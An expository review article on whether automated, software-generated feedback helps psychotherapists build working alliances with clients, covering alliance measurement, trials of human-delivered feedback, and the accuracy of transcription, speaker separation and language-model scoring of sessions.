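# Automated feedback for psychotherapists: does it help counselors build alliances with clients?

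## The working alliance and the case for automated feedback

Automated feedback for psychotherapists is software that scores a counselor's work from a recording or transcript of a session and suggests improvements. One hope is that it will help counselors build a stronger working alliance ("alliance"), the collaborative relationship between client and counselor that is associated with better results in therapy. Whether it works matters to anyone who helps people by talking with them, including licensed therapists, trainees and peer supporters.

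At the end of a fifty-minute session, a client thanks the counselor, agrees to come at the same time next week, and leaves. The counselor thinks the session went well and may be right, but the client may have felt misunderstood for most of the hour and been too polite to mention it. The next client is already in the waiting room, and the counselor has no reliable way to tell how the session went.

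### Goals, tasks and bond

Most researchers define the alliance as the psychologist Edward Bordin did in 1979. Under his definition, client and counselor have a strong alliance when they agree on the goals of therapy, agree on the tasks meant to achieve them, and have a bond of trust and liking. *Evaluation of assessment instruments for working alliance in psychological interventions with adolescents* (Martins, Jolić Marjanović and colleagues, 2025) describes this definition as still widely accepted. Bordin meant it to fit every kind of therapy, though he expected therapies to differ in how they relied on each part.

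Any part of the alliance can fail while the others hold. Suppose a client wants help with sleeping, but the counselor decides that the real trouble is the client's marriage. They may like each other and work hard, but they are working on different problems. Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* that such mismatched goals can easily arise at the start of counseling.

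Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, illustrate a failure over tasks with a real session, changing the personal details. A client with generalized anxiety is in the fifth session of cognitive behavioral therapy and is supposed to be keeping a diary of worrying thoughts. The client shares the goal of getting over the worries but calls the diary "damned silly stuff", then almost immediately defers to the therapist as the expert. The therapist asks what exactly is silly, rather than taking the deference at face value and moving on with the plan, and learns that the client is afraid of where an honest look might lead.

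Problems in the bond are harder to notice. For example, a client who has started drinking again may sense disapproval from the counselor and not mention the drinking at the next session. Li and colleagues write that clients who feel their counselor cares about them are more willing to talk about actions and thoughts they are not proud of.

Flückiger and colleagues argue that although one can identify an exchange that strengthened or damaged the alliance, no single reply constitutes it. A counselor makes an empathic statement at a particular moment, whereas the alliance is a quality of the whole collaboration and can take weeks to form. Software that labels what a counselor says can therefore count empathic statements perfectly and still be wrong about the alliance.

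### Three people can rate it, and they disagree

The standard questionnaire is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989 with 36 items. Researchers now often use shorter forms. Mosavi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Data mining techniques in psychotherapy*, gave out a short form after every session, on which clients rated 12 statements from 1 to 5 and therapists rated 10. A typical WAI item for clients is "We agree on what is important for me to work on." Another version, for an outside observer who watches the session or reads a transcript of it, has 12 items such as "There is mutual trust between the client and counselor."

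We need two statistics to judge how well the ratings match. A correlation measures how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they have a perfect rising one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. An effect size (d) is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

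Tryon, Blackwell and Hammel (2007) pooled 53 studies in *A meta-analytic examination of client–therapist perspectives of the working alliance* and found a correlation of .36 between clients' and therapists' ratings of the alliance. Clients gave higher ratings than therapists, with an effect size of 0.63. *A meta-analysis of client–therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (2025), which pooled 40 studies of clients with eating or anxiety disorders, also found that clients gave higher ratings, with an effect size of 0.41.

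On average, therapists if anything underrate the alliance, and a constant error like that could be corrected by adding a fixed amount to their ratings. The bigger problem is that their ratings correlate with clients' ratings at only .36. This means that only about 13% of the variation in clients' ratings is associated with variation in therapists' ratings, so therapists have difficulty telling satisfied clients from unsatisfied ones. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health and addiction treatment* (2025) found even weaker correlations among young people and their therapists. Therapists who generally reported stronger alliances did not generally receive higher ratings from clients (−0.01). Within a single therapist's caseload, the clients who felt unusually close to the therapist were not reliably the ones to whom the therapist felt unusually close (.14,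 not statistically significant).

Some of the disagreement is inherent because, as Martins and colleagues point out, the alliance consists partly of private experience, so nobody can observe all of it. Questionnaires capture some of that experience, but the answers also reflect things like a wish to please or a habit of ticking high numbers. Trained observers avoid these problems, but they take much more time and see only outward behavior. Flückiger and colleagues suggest that the raters may also be making different comparisons. A therapist may have other clients in mind, while a client may be thinking of a previous doctor who didn't listen. According to Mosavi and colleagues, therapists' and clients' views can differ early on and seem to converge toward the end of successful therapies.

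Observers do not fully agree among themselves either. Li and colleagues had three trained annotators score 79 text-based sessions using a detailed manual that the annotators had helped write. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.76 for goals, 0.66 for tasks and 0.65 for the bond. A program that reads a transcript has the same blind spot as these observers, and if its developers train or check it against human ratings, they will be relying on ratings that are somewhat inconsistent.

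Clients', observers' and therapists' ratings of the alliance predict the results of therapy about equally well. In the pooled data of Flückiger and colleagues, the correlation with outcome is .25 for clients' ratings and .22 for both observers' and therapists'. The client's rating matters most because the alliance is meant to help the client.

### How much the alliance matters

The same meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) is the main source on alliance and outcome. It covers 295 independent samples and around 30,000 clients. The overall correlation is .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299), which corresponds to an effect size of 0.58. Squaring the correlation shows that the alliance accounts for about 8% of the differences in how clients fare.

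The 8% figure is easier to judge if clients are divided into a better and a worse half by alliance, and again by outcome. If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of .278 implies that about 59% of the clients with better alliances end up in the better half for outcome, compared with 41% of those with worse alliances. This is a real advantage, but alliance is far from determining outcome. The correlation is very stable by the standards of this field, since a 2011 meta-analysis found the same figure to three decimal places. Individual studies vary a good deal around it, but only 2% of the 295 samples had a correlation below zero.

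It is harder to tell whether the alliance improves outcomes or improvement strengthens the alliance. Clients who are already feeling better may come to like their counselor more, in which case feedback on the alliance would target a result of good therapy rather than a cause. The timing of the ratings gives some reason to worry about this, because the alliance's correlation with outcome was .22 when clients or others rated it within the first five sessions and .30 when they rated it near the end. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2020), by an overlapping group of researchers, reports that the early alliance predicted about 5% of the variation in outcome. That study followed alliance and symptoms over the first seven sessions and found that the link ran both ways, as summarized in *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in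 Sweden*.

Researchers usually test whether one thing causes another with a randomized trial, in which they assign people to conditions by chance, so that any difference between the groups too large to be luck must come from the treatment. But they can't ethically assign clients to a bad alliance, and it is hard to see how they could. Flückiger and colleagues therefore rely on indirect evidence. In 66 studies, researchers had also calculated the correlation between alliance and outcome after adjusting for factors such as how ill clients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. The correlation fell only from .25 to .22, and the drop was not statistically significant. This counts against the view that the alliance is just a by-product of early improvement, although researchers can adjust only for what they measured. Trials of feedback are more useful than more correlational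 studies because researchers can randomize counselors to receive feedback or not.

### Counselors differ, and experience does not sort it out

If the alliance depended wholly on the client, feedback to therapists could do little to improve it. Some people do find it easier than others to trust a stranger. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007), in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*, tried to separate the client's contribution from the therapist's, using data from 331 clients of 80 therapists at American university counseling centers. Clients filled in the WAI before their fourth session and the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire on distress and daily functioning, at the start and end of therapy.

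Therapists whose clients rated the alliance higher on average also had clients with better outcomes. A therapist one standard deviation above the mean for alliance could expect clients to finish 5.8 points better on the OQ-45, after adjustment for their starting scores. That difference is roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of final scores. But among clients of the same therapist, those who reported a stronger alliance did not do significantly better than those who reported a weaker one. Baldwin and colleagues take this as evidence against the by-product view, because if early improvement produced the good ratings, the pattern should also appear among clients of the same therapist.

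This result is appealing for training counselors because the therapist's contribution to the alliance seems to be what matters. But the data included only about four clients per therapist, so each average is rough, and the centers did not assign clients at random. Therapists who form good alliances may also be good at other things, and those may explain their clients' outcomes. Later studies have not all agreed. Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, looked at a much larger body of studies and again concluded that differences between therapists matter more than differences between clients. In the 2025 study of young people, by contrast, therapists with generally higher ratings had no better outcomes, while the individual client's own sense of the alliance did predict outcome. Alice Coyne, in a doctoral dissertation at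 the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described the results of the few studies that separate therapist and client differences as mixed. The case for feedback requires only that counselors differ in the alliances they form and that they can change some of what makes them differ, and the evidence for this is fairly good.

Weaker counselors may not catch up just by practicing. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) used about 18 years of records from the counseling center of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 clients. It followed the same therapists over time, which earlier studies had mostly not done. As the therapists gained experience, their clients' outcomes got very slightly worse on average, though some therapists improved and experienced therapists lost fewer clients in the first two sessions.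 Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis on other data in 2022 and, according to FORRT's catalogue of replication studies, found largely no association between experience and outcome. It is therefore safer to conclude that therapists do not reliably improve with experience than that they get worse.

Those studies measured outcomes, and there is less evidence on how experience affects the alliance. In *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, clients of trainees rated the alliance about the same as clients of experienced therapists did. However, Goldberg and colleagues cite a study of 23 trainees whose alliances improved during training, according to both the trainees and their clients, though the clients' symptoms did not improve any faster. Perhaps therapists learn something about alliances during training and then stop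 improving.

### What a supervisor sees

The therapists at that university center could look up each client's OQ-45 scores at any time. Scores of this kind can be useful. A meta-analysis of six trials found that feedback on clients' progress reduced the differences in effectiveness between therapists (*Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*). But a score that shows a client getting worse contains no information about what the therapist did in the session or might have done instead.

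Supervision is supposed to fill this gap. Trainees at the same center had one to three hours of supervision a week, and supervisors had to watch recordings of selected sessions. Licensed therapists had to complete 24 hours of continuing education every two years and had about an hour of in-house training a month, but Goldberg and colleagues don't mention anyone watching these therapists' sessions.

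Supervisors lack the time to watch most sessions, because watching one takes as long as holding it. A trainee who sees ten clients a week produces about ten hours of recordings, and the supervisor has perhaps two hours, most of which should be spent talking with the trainee. For most sessions, the supervisor therefore has to rely on the trainee's own account, even though a counselor's impression of the alliance is a poor guide to the client's. Li and colleagues also argue that supervisors' feedback takes a lot of labor and arrives late, and they give this as a reason to have language models do some of the work. A program could review every session and give feedback the same evening.

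### The argument in six premises

This is why automated feedback is appealing, but the conclusion that it helps counselors build alliances with clients depends on six separate claims.

1. Counselors vary in the alliances they form, and they do not correct themselves through ordinary practice.
2. Software can judge sessions well enough for its comments to be worth acting on.
3. Feedback changes what counselors say.
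4. The change carries over to real clients, and does not stay behind in the exercise or the role-play where the counselor learned it.
5. Those clients then feel a stronger alliance.
6. The errors in the feedback do less harm than the correct feedback does good.

Someone could accept any five of these claims and still reasonably reject the conclusion. Good scores are useless if counselors ignore them, and a counselor who has learned to ask more open questions may seem no warmer to clients than before. For most sessions, the realistic alternative to the software is no feedback at all, so it does not have to match an expert supervisor who has watched the whole session. This makes the second claim easier to satisfy than it looks. It does not make the sixth easier, because giving no feedback avoids the risk of giving mistaken feedback.

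The effects of feedback also shrink at each step from counselor skill to alliance to client outcome. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025), which draws on 130 studies, reports a correlation of .39 between rapport building and the alliance that followed. If feedback improved a counselor's rapport building by half a standard deviation, a medium effect, and the whole correlation were causal, a generous assumption, the alliance would improve by roughly 0.2 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.39). Under the same assumption about the .278 correlation between alliance and outcome, clients' outcomes would improve by about 0.05 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.278).

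A simple randomized trial needs about 400 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, and more than 5,000 in each group for a difference of 0.05. A trial with a few dozen counselors could therefore miss a real improvement in the alliance, and would almost certainly miss the resulting improvement in clients' symptoms.

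## What happened when people, not software, gave the feedback

Therapists received feedback on their sessions long before software could analyze a transcript. In some trials, they saw their clients' ratings of the alliance, and in others, experts watched recordings and graded the therapists' skill. The results are a benchmark for automated feedback. Software that estimates a client's rating can at best match it, so if seeing the real rating does not help therapists form better alliances, seeing an estimate is unlikely to help either.

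### Showing therapists how clients rate the alliance

*In Psychotherapy With Severe Patients Discouraging News May Be Worse Than No News* (Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano, 2018) reports one of the larger trials, in which 547 clients of 28 therapists at an outpatient clinic in Santiago, Chile, were randomly assigned to five groups. Therapists received no feedback about clients in one group. For each of the other four groups, they received a different kind of weekly feedback: the client's answers on the WAI, the client's answers on a symptom questionnaire, both, or a progress report that charted the client's symptoms and warned when the client was doing worse than expected. The researchers spread each therapist's clients across the groups so that a few gifted therapists could not skew the result. Therapists found the feedback at the top of the client's chart before the next session and were free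 to ignore it.

The alliance grew at nearly the same rate in all five groups. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large 95% of the time (p = .95). Feedback also made no difference to symptoms or attendance, and it didn't help clients who were doing worse than expected, the group that had benefited most in earlier research.

Therapists in an American trial of treatment for alcohol use disorder had more help using their clients' ratings. *Effects of Therapist Feedback on the Therapeutic Alliance and Alcohol Use Outcomes* (Maisto, Schlauch and colleagues, 2020) covers 155 clients and only six therapists. The clients had 12 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy and rated the alliance after each one. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Does providing feedback to therapists about their rapport with patients improve patient drinking outcomes?*, therapists in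 the feedback condition went over the ratings in weekly supervision, where supervisors encouraged them to use the suggestions on the feedback report. The other therapists also had weekly supervision, but discussed the alliance only if they had a specific worry about it.

The alliance improved equally during treatment for the 51 clients whose therapists saw the ratings and the 104 whose therapists did not. Drinking fell in both groups. The only difference favored the group without feedback, whose clients were abstinent on more days around the seventh session. The alliance seemed to matter in the short run, since when clients rated it above their own usual level, they drank less until the next session. But the ratings did not predict drinking over the following year.

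The trial had six therapists, so a single unusually warm one could change the result. Four of the six also worked first without feedback and later with it, so the comparison partly mixes the effect of feedback with changes over time. The trial is weak evidence on its own, but its result agrees with that of the much larger trial in Chile.

Two smaller studies also found no significant benefit. *The short-term effect on alliance and satisfaction of using patient feedback scales* (Rise, Eriksen and colleagues, 2012) compared eight Norwegian therapists who used very short feedback questionnaires with 17 who did not. Clients answer questions about how they are doing and how they found the session, and the therapist discusses the answers with them. The trial had 75 clients. After six weeks, those in the feedback group were more motivated, but their alliances were no stronger, according to the review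 *Feedback from Outcome Measures and Treatment Effectiveness, Treatment Efficiency, and Collaborative Practice*.

The other study, *Systematic Client Feedback in Youth Mental Health and Addiction Care*, compared two groups of young people without randomizing them. After four months, the average alliance rating was 4.19 with feedback and 4.06 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly what one could hope for from a good feedback program.

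The clearest positive result comes from Connolly Gibbons, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized controlled trial evaluating feedback to community-based therapists*. Therapists at four community clinics received weekly feedback on their clients' symptoms. For randomly chosen clients, they also saw ratings of how much the client trusted and respected them. Both groups received symptom feedback, so the trial isolates the effect of the relationship ratings. Among the 185 clients analyzed, those whose therapists saw these ratings improved more over about eleven weeks on the main outcome, how well they managed their social roles and activities (effect size 0.22). Their symptoms also improved more, as did their trust in and respect for their therapists.

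Trust and respect are part of the bond between client and therapist, so this result does not show whether feedback can help them agree on goals and tasks. Politeness may also explain part of the gain in trust, if clients gave kinder ratings because they suspected their therapist was reading them. It is a less likely explanation for the gain in daily functioning. The trial is a good reason not to dismiss feedback on the relationship, but it is only one trial, and the evidence against such feedback includes a larger one.

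### Feedback on symptoms has a better record

Researchers have studied feedback on symptoms, called routine outcome monitoring, far more than feedback on the alliance. The client fills in a short questionnaire before each session. In the best-known system, a program compares the scores with the expected course of recovery and warns the therapist if the client falls behind.

*Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* (Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the meta-analyses published up to then. An early meta-analysis of three studies found an average effect of 0.39. Another, of nine randomized trials, found effects between 0.23 and 0.33, and one of twelve studies found only 0.10, with no detectable benefit at follow-up. In an analysis of five studies, 12% of clients got worse with feedback, compared with 20% without it, and 45% improved with feedback, compared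 with 22% without it. *Progress feedback narrows the gap between more and less effective therapists*, the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, drew on 4,549 participants and 131 therapists, so the evidence on progress feedback is also much broader than the evidence on alliance feedback.

Most of the benefit goes to clients who are not improving as expected. Therapists tend to be optimistic, which according to Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano can keep them from noticing in time that a client is getting worse. A warning gives them new information about a client who needs something different. Clients' alliance ratings could in principle do the same, since therapists' own ratings match them poorly. But Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano also cite a study in which Mikeal and colleagues separated the two parts of a common feedback system. Clients did about equally well whether therapists received feedback on progress,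 on the alliance or on both.

Van Oenen and colleagues noted that earlier trials generally measured success with the same questionnaire that therapists saw, so therapists may have steered sessions toward its questions without helping the client much in other ways. When planning their own trial, for people in acute crisis in Amsterdam, they added a separate alliance questionnaire that was not part of the feedback. They also noted that nobody yet knew whether feedback on the alliance improves it.

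### Prompting clients to speak up

If therapists do little with their clients' ratings, perhaps clients should raise problems themselves. Stefana, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Novel Web-Based Intervention to Enhance Therapeutic Relationships*, tested this idea with 475 Americans already in therapy. After each session over ten weeks, clients in the intervention group answered 12 online questions about their feelings toward the therapist. They then read a standard message encouraging them to discuss those feelings in therapy. The researchers sent nothing to the therapists.

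Distress fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the overall alliance did not differ significantly between them. Clients who answered the questions came to see the relationship as slightly less genuine (an effect size of −0.27), while the control group's view did not change. Stefana and colleagues suggest that the clients had become more realistic about the relationship. They may be right, but the intervention, though meant to improve the relationship, could just as well have made clients dwell on its faults.

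The trial lost too many participants to be conclusive. By the end, 73% of the intervention group and 46% of the control group had dropped out, and the main analysis included only 166 clients. In the intervention group, those who dropped out had reported weaker relationships with their therapists at the start, so the clients with the most to gain were the most likely to be missing. Nearly half of the original participants had also been in therapy for more than two years, and a relationship that long is probably hard to change. The therapists received no feedback, so the trial is at most indirect evidence of how feedback affects them.

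### Grading the therapist's skill

A therapist who learns that a client feels misunderstood still has to work out why. Feedback on skill is more specific because an expert watches the session and comments on what the therapist did. *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* (Weck, Junga and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of feedback with 67 trainee therapists and 114 clients with major depression. The clients were due to receive 20 sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. The study randomly assigned both trainees and clients to groups with or without feedback.

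*Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence, and the Therapeutic Alliance* (Maaß, Witthöft and colleagues, 2025), which later used the same data to follow competence and alliance over time, describes the feedback in more detail. Eleven licensed psychologists scored recordings of sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 on a 14-item scale, with items such as setting an agenda and guided discovery (using questions to help clients reach conclusions). Trainees received their scores, an account of how they had improved and brief written suggestions. Trainees in the control group received feedback only after the last session. Apart from the human scorers, the feedback given during therapy is very close to what developers of automated feedback want to provide.

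The trainees who received feedback became more competent than the others, according to the psychologists' ratings. But the alliance grew equally in both groups, whether clients or therapists rated it, and depression also fell equally. In terms of the six premises, feedback changed what therapists did, but that change had no measurable effect on the alliance.

There are reasons for caution about both halves of this result. The psychologists who scored the sessions also wrote the feedback and knew which trainees were receiving it, so they may have been inclined to see improvement. Trainees may also have learned to do well on the 14 items, which mostly concern the techniques of one therapy. A therapist can get better at a technique such as setting an agenda without the client feeling better understood. As for the alliance, both groups already had supervision about every fourth session, so the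 trial tested what written feedback adds to supervision, not whether feedback is better than nothing.

In the wider research on supervision, the effect on the alliance differs greatly depending on whether the comparison group also received supervision. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven controlled trials that measured the alliance. Overall, supervision improved it by 0.52 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.24 to 1.27, so the true effect could be zero or very large. The effect was 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) compared with no supervision, and 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) compared with another form of supervision.

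An effect of 1.12 is implausibly large compared with other effects in this field. It comes from four comparisons, and Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Still, the pattern is encouraging for automated feedback, because a practicing counselor whose sessions nobody watches is more like the therapists without supervision than like Weck's trainees. However, supervisors do much more than give feedback. They know the client's history, answer questions and reassure a therapist after a bad week, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if the therapist received only scores and comments.

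### Why accurate feedback might not help

Researchers have offered several explanations for the disappointing results, and they have different implications for software.

Clients may rate the alliance so highly that there is little room for improvement. The Recovery Research Institute reports that most clients in the alcohol trial did so. Their therapists said the feedback matched their own impression in 93% of cases, so they seldom learned that anything was wrong. That is more agreement than the usual correlation of .36 between clients' and therapists' ratings would suggest, but it is easy to agree when nearly every rating is high. The clients also knew that their therapists might see the ratings, which probably made them less frank.

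High ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because the alliance grew during treatment in the alcohol trial and in Weck's, so ratings had some room to rise. Connolly Gibbons and colleagues also found a gain in trust. If politeness is part of the problem, software has an advantage over the benchmark, because a program working from a transcript does not need the client to complain. It would still have to detect dissatisfaction in what the client said, and a client who is too polite to give a low rating may be equally polite during the session.

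Another possible explanation is that the feedback showed therapists a problem but not how to address it. Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano favor this explanation for their trial. Their therapists received raw questionnaire answers without advice, whereas therapists in many earlier trials had "clinical support tools", which help them find out why a client isn't progressing and suggest what to do. In two of those trials, adding the tools doubled the chance of a clinically significant improvement among clients at risk of a bad outcome. The tools included a measure of the alliance, but neither trial tested its effect separately.

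Other evidence fits this explanation less well. In trials of one widely used symptom-feedback system, effect sizes ranged from 0.12 to 0.75 with the tools and from 0.28 to 0.44 without them, so the tools were not clearly necessary. Therapists in the alcohol trial got suggestions and had a supervisor to discuss them with, and Weck's trainees got written advice from experts, but neither group formed better alliances than its controls. Perhaps advice is not enough either, and therapists need to practice the skill before they can use it with a client.

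A German trial should help answer this. In *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*, Berning, Sell and colleagues (2024) plan to randomize 240 trainees to deliberate practice, structured feedback, both, or ordinary teaching of the same length. Deliberate practice means repeating an exercise for one weak skill, with corrective feedback each time. All trainees will attend three workshops on handling difficult moments in therapy, including ruptures in the alliance. About 1,000 of their clients will then fill in a questionnaire after every session for 24 weeks.

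The size of that trial matters because most of the others were too small to detect a modest benefit. In both the alcohol trial and Weck's trial of 114 clients, a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. Under the generous assumptions set out earlier, a medium improvement in a therapist's skill would raise the alliance by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Weck and colleagues could therefore have got the same result even if better technique did strengthen the alliance by that much.

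Repeated measurement makes a trial more sensitive, because researchers can compare how fast clients change. Connolly Gibbons and colleagues used it to detect an effect of 0.22 with only 185 clients. The Chilean trial also measured the alliance at every session and had over 100 clients in each group, so its result is the most informative of the negative ones. But half of its clients came for six sessions or fewer, so their therapists had few chances to respond. Given these trials, a large benefit from alliance ratings is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

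Finally, therapists may not have used the feedback. In interviews after the Chilean trial, about 65% of therapists said they had used it sometimes or always, and the rest mostly said they had forgotten about it or lacked time. Van Oenen and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which clients who were doing badly benefited from symptom feedback only if their therapists reported using it. But when Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano repeated their analysis with only the therapists who had used the feedback, the results did not change. In the alcohol trial, therapists reported applying the feedback to a considerable or great extent in over 96% of cases, and it still did not improve the alliance.

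These are the therapists' own accounts. Neither research team checked what therapists did differently in sessions after reading the feedback, so we cannot tell whether the therapists changed the wrong things or changed nothing. Researchers could find out from recordings, and software that codes sessions would make this much cheaper.

### When feedback does harm

In Chile, some clients did worse when their therapists received feedback. Among clients who had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, symptoms fell fastest when the therapist received no feedback. The pattern was similar for clients who began with severe symptoms and then failed to progress. Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano suggest that getting bad news every week may have discouraged the therapists or made them insecure.

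In both cases, the three groups whose therapists saw information about symptoms did significantly worse than the control group, but the group whose therapists saw only the alliance ratings did not. One result suggested that alliance ratings might also backfire. Among clients who were not progressing and tended to be open about themselves, the alliance grew more slowly when therapists saw the ratings than when they received no feedback.

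These findings may well be flukes. Only about 11% of the clients had been in a psychiatric hospital, which leaves roughly a dozen in each of the five groups. The researchers also tested many client and therapist characteristics against several outcomes, so some results would be significant by chance. Feedback could still plausibly do harm, and the best evidence for that comes from outside therapy.

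In 1996 the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi published *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, a meta-analysis of 607 effects of feedback on many kinds of tasks. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it made performance worse in more than a third of cases. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback tends to work better when it directs people's attention to the task and how to improve at it than when it makes them think about themselves, for instance about whether they are any good at their job.

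On this theory, giving a therapist a low alliance rating is risky. The rating concerns whether a client trusts and likes them, so it is easy to take personally, and it doesn't include guidance on what to change. A comment that the therapist interrupted a client four times while they were talking about a divorce is also unwelcome, but the therapist can act on it in the next session.

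## How software scores a session and how accurate it is

To point out that a counselor interrupted a client four times, software needs an accurate record of who said what. Most systems produce that record in stages. Someone records the session, a speech recognition program turns the sound into text, and another program identifies which words the counselor spoke. A language model then scores the transcript and writes a report. A mistake at any stage carries over into the later ones.

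### From sound to text

Text-based counseling needs no transcription, which is probably one reason researchers use it so often. Spoken sessions must be transcribed first. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) used video recordings of 1,131 sessions with 155 clients at a German university clinic. Trained assistants checked the sound quality and kept only recordings with exactly two speakers. WhisperX, a program based on OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, then transcribed the sessions on the institution's own servers, so no client's words went to an outside company.

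The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. When Eberhardt and colleagues compared automatic transcripts of 342 sessions with human ones, the rate was about 27%. Most of the meaning still survived, with matching sentences scoring 0.90 on average on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. Some errors matter more than others, such as losing "not" rather than "really". In 2020, *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* reported an error rate of 25% overall but 34% for sentences about harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

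Newer programs can do much better on clear speech. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found an average error rate of about 10% for one of them, with a range of 3% to 32% across 13 speakers. Poor recordings are harder to transcribe. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reported an error rate of 45% in recordings of primary care visits, but described this as a likely overestimate.

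Speech recognition also tends to leave out hesitations such as "um", which may be informative. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Whisper made errors in only about 9% of words spoken by older people, but a disproportionate share of the words it dropped were hesitations. In *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency* (2023), Ryu, Heisig and colleagues studied 28 therapy sessions and found that clients who hesitated more rated the alliance higher (a correlation of .44), perhaps because they were speaking more freely.

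### Who said what

The German clinic recorded each session with a single microphone, so software had to separate the two voices. It converted each stretch of speech into a numerical voice profile and grouped similar profiles. The assistants picked out a sample of at least ten seconds of each person's voice so that the groups could be matched to people.

A program can also infer the speakers' roles from what they say. In the study of primary care visits, this worked 95% of the time, but only on conversations whose voices were already correctly separated. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026), a paper on clinical interviews, uses one measure for speech that the software assigned to the wrong person and another that also includes speech it missed. Without the second measure, a system could look accurate because it skipped the difficult parts.

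Attributing speech to the wrong person can distort a session's score more than getting words wrong. If a client asks "What do you think is wrong with me?" and the software assigns the question to the counselor, it credits the counselor with an open question. The simplest remedy is to give each person a separate microphone. *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (Shi, Balazia and colleagues, 2026) used separate audio for each speaker, which was available because the interviews took place over video. Online therapy could also record each speaker separately.

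Some systems also remove personal details before scoring. Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, did this with sessions for people with psychosis. They note that this sometimes removed names and places that mattered for judging the session. They also kept only the transcripts, which don't record tone of voice, so an empathic sentence looked the same whether the therapist sounded warm or bored.

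### Counting what the counselor does

The simplest way to score a transcript is behavior coding, in which a coder labels each utterance by type. In motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps clients find their own reasons to change, coders count behaviors such as open questions and reflections (replies that restate or deepen what the client said). Rating fidelity, or how closely a session follows the intended therapy, takes more judgment because the rater has to decide, for instance, whether the therapist chose a suitable technique. Judging the alliance as a whole is harder still, because a transcript captures only part of it.

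Language models can now do behavior coding about as well as people. *Move by Move* (2026) tested one on 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions and training demonstrations. Pairs of human annotators agreed at an average of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model generally agreed with the annotators more closely than they agreed with one another.

Models are less accurate at rating fidelity. Pillai and colleagues used a scale with 60 yes-or-no items, six for each of ten skills, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework. Two expert supervisors rated 30 sessions. On the ten sessions that both rated, their agreement was 0.71 on a similar scale, where 0 means chance agreement. The preferred model's agreement with the experts was only 0.46. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose among 45 combinations of model and method using the same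 30 sessions.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on how it was questioned. When it answered all 60 items at once, its balanced accuracy was 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50. When it handled one skill at a time, this rose to 0.72. Finding relevant passages before scoring also helped, because the model reached only 0.67 when it scored first and looked for evidence afterwards. But a larger model did about as well with all 60 items at once, so the same method may not suit other models.

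Pillai and colleagues also scored 102 sessions from a separate trial in which one therapist gave some clients cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) and others supportive conversation. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five specific techniques, and four of the differences were significant. This is reassuring, but therapists need feedback on how good their CBT is, and telling good CBT from mediocre CBT is harder than telling CBT from supportive conversation.

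In the last stage, the program writes a report on the three techniques with the lowest scores, giving one sentence of praise and one suggestion for each. Mental health experts rated the suggestions 4.62 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on, but they hardly agreed on which of two versions of the same report was better. Because the program always selects three techniques, the report identifies three weaknesses even after an excellent session. Some of the lowest scores will be low by mistake, so some suggestions will be about problems the therapist doesn't have.

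### Why published accuracy varies so much

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed studies of language models that grade health-related text. In 13 of them, the correlation between the models' scores and experts' scores ranged from .40 to .94, with a median of .69. Open-ended counseling was among the tasks with the lowest correlations.

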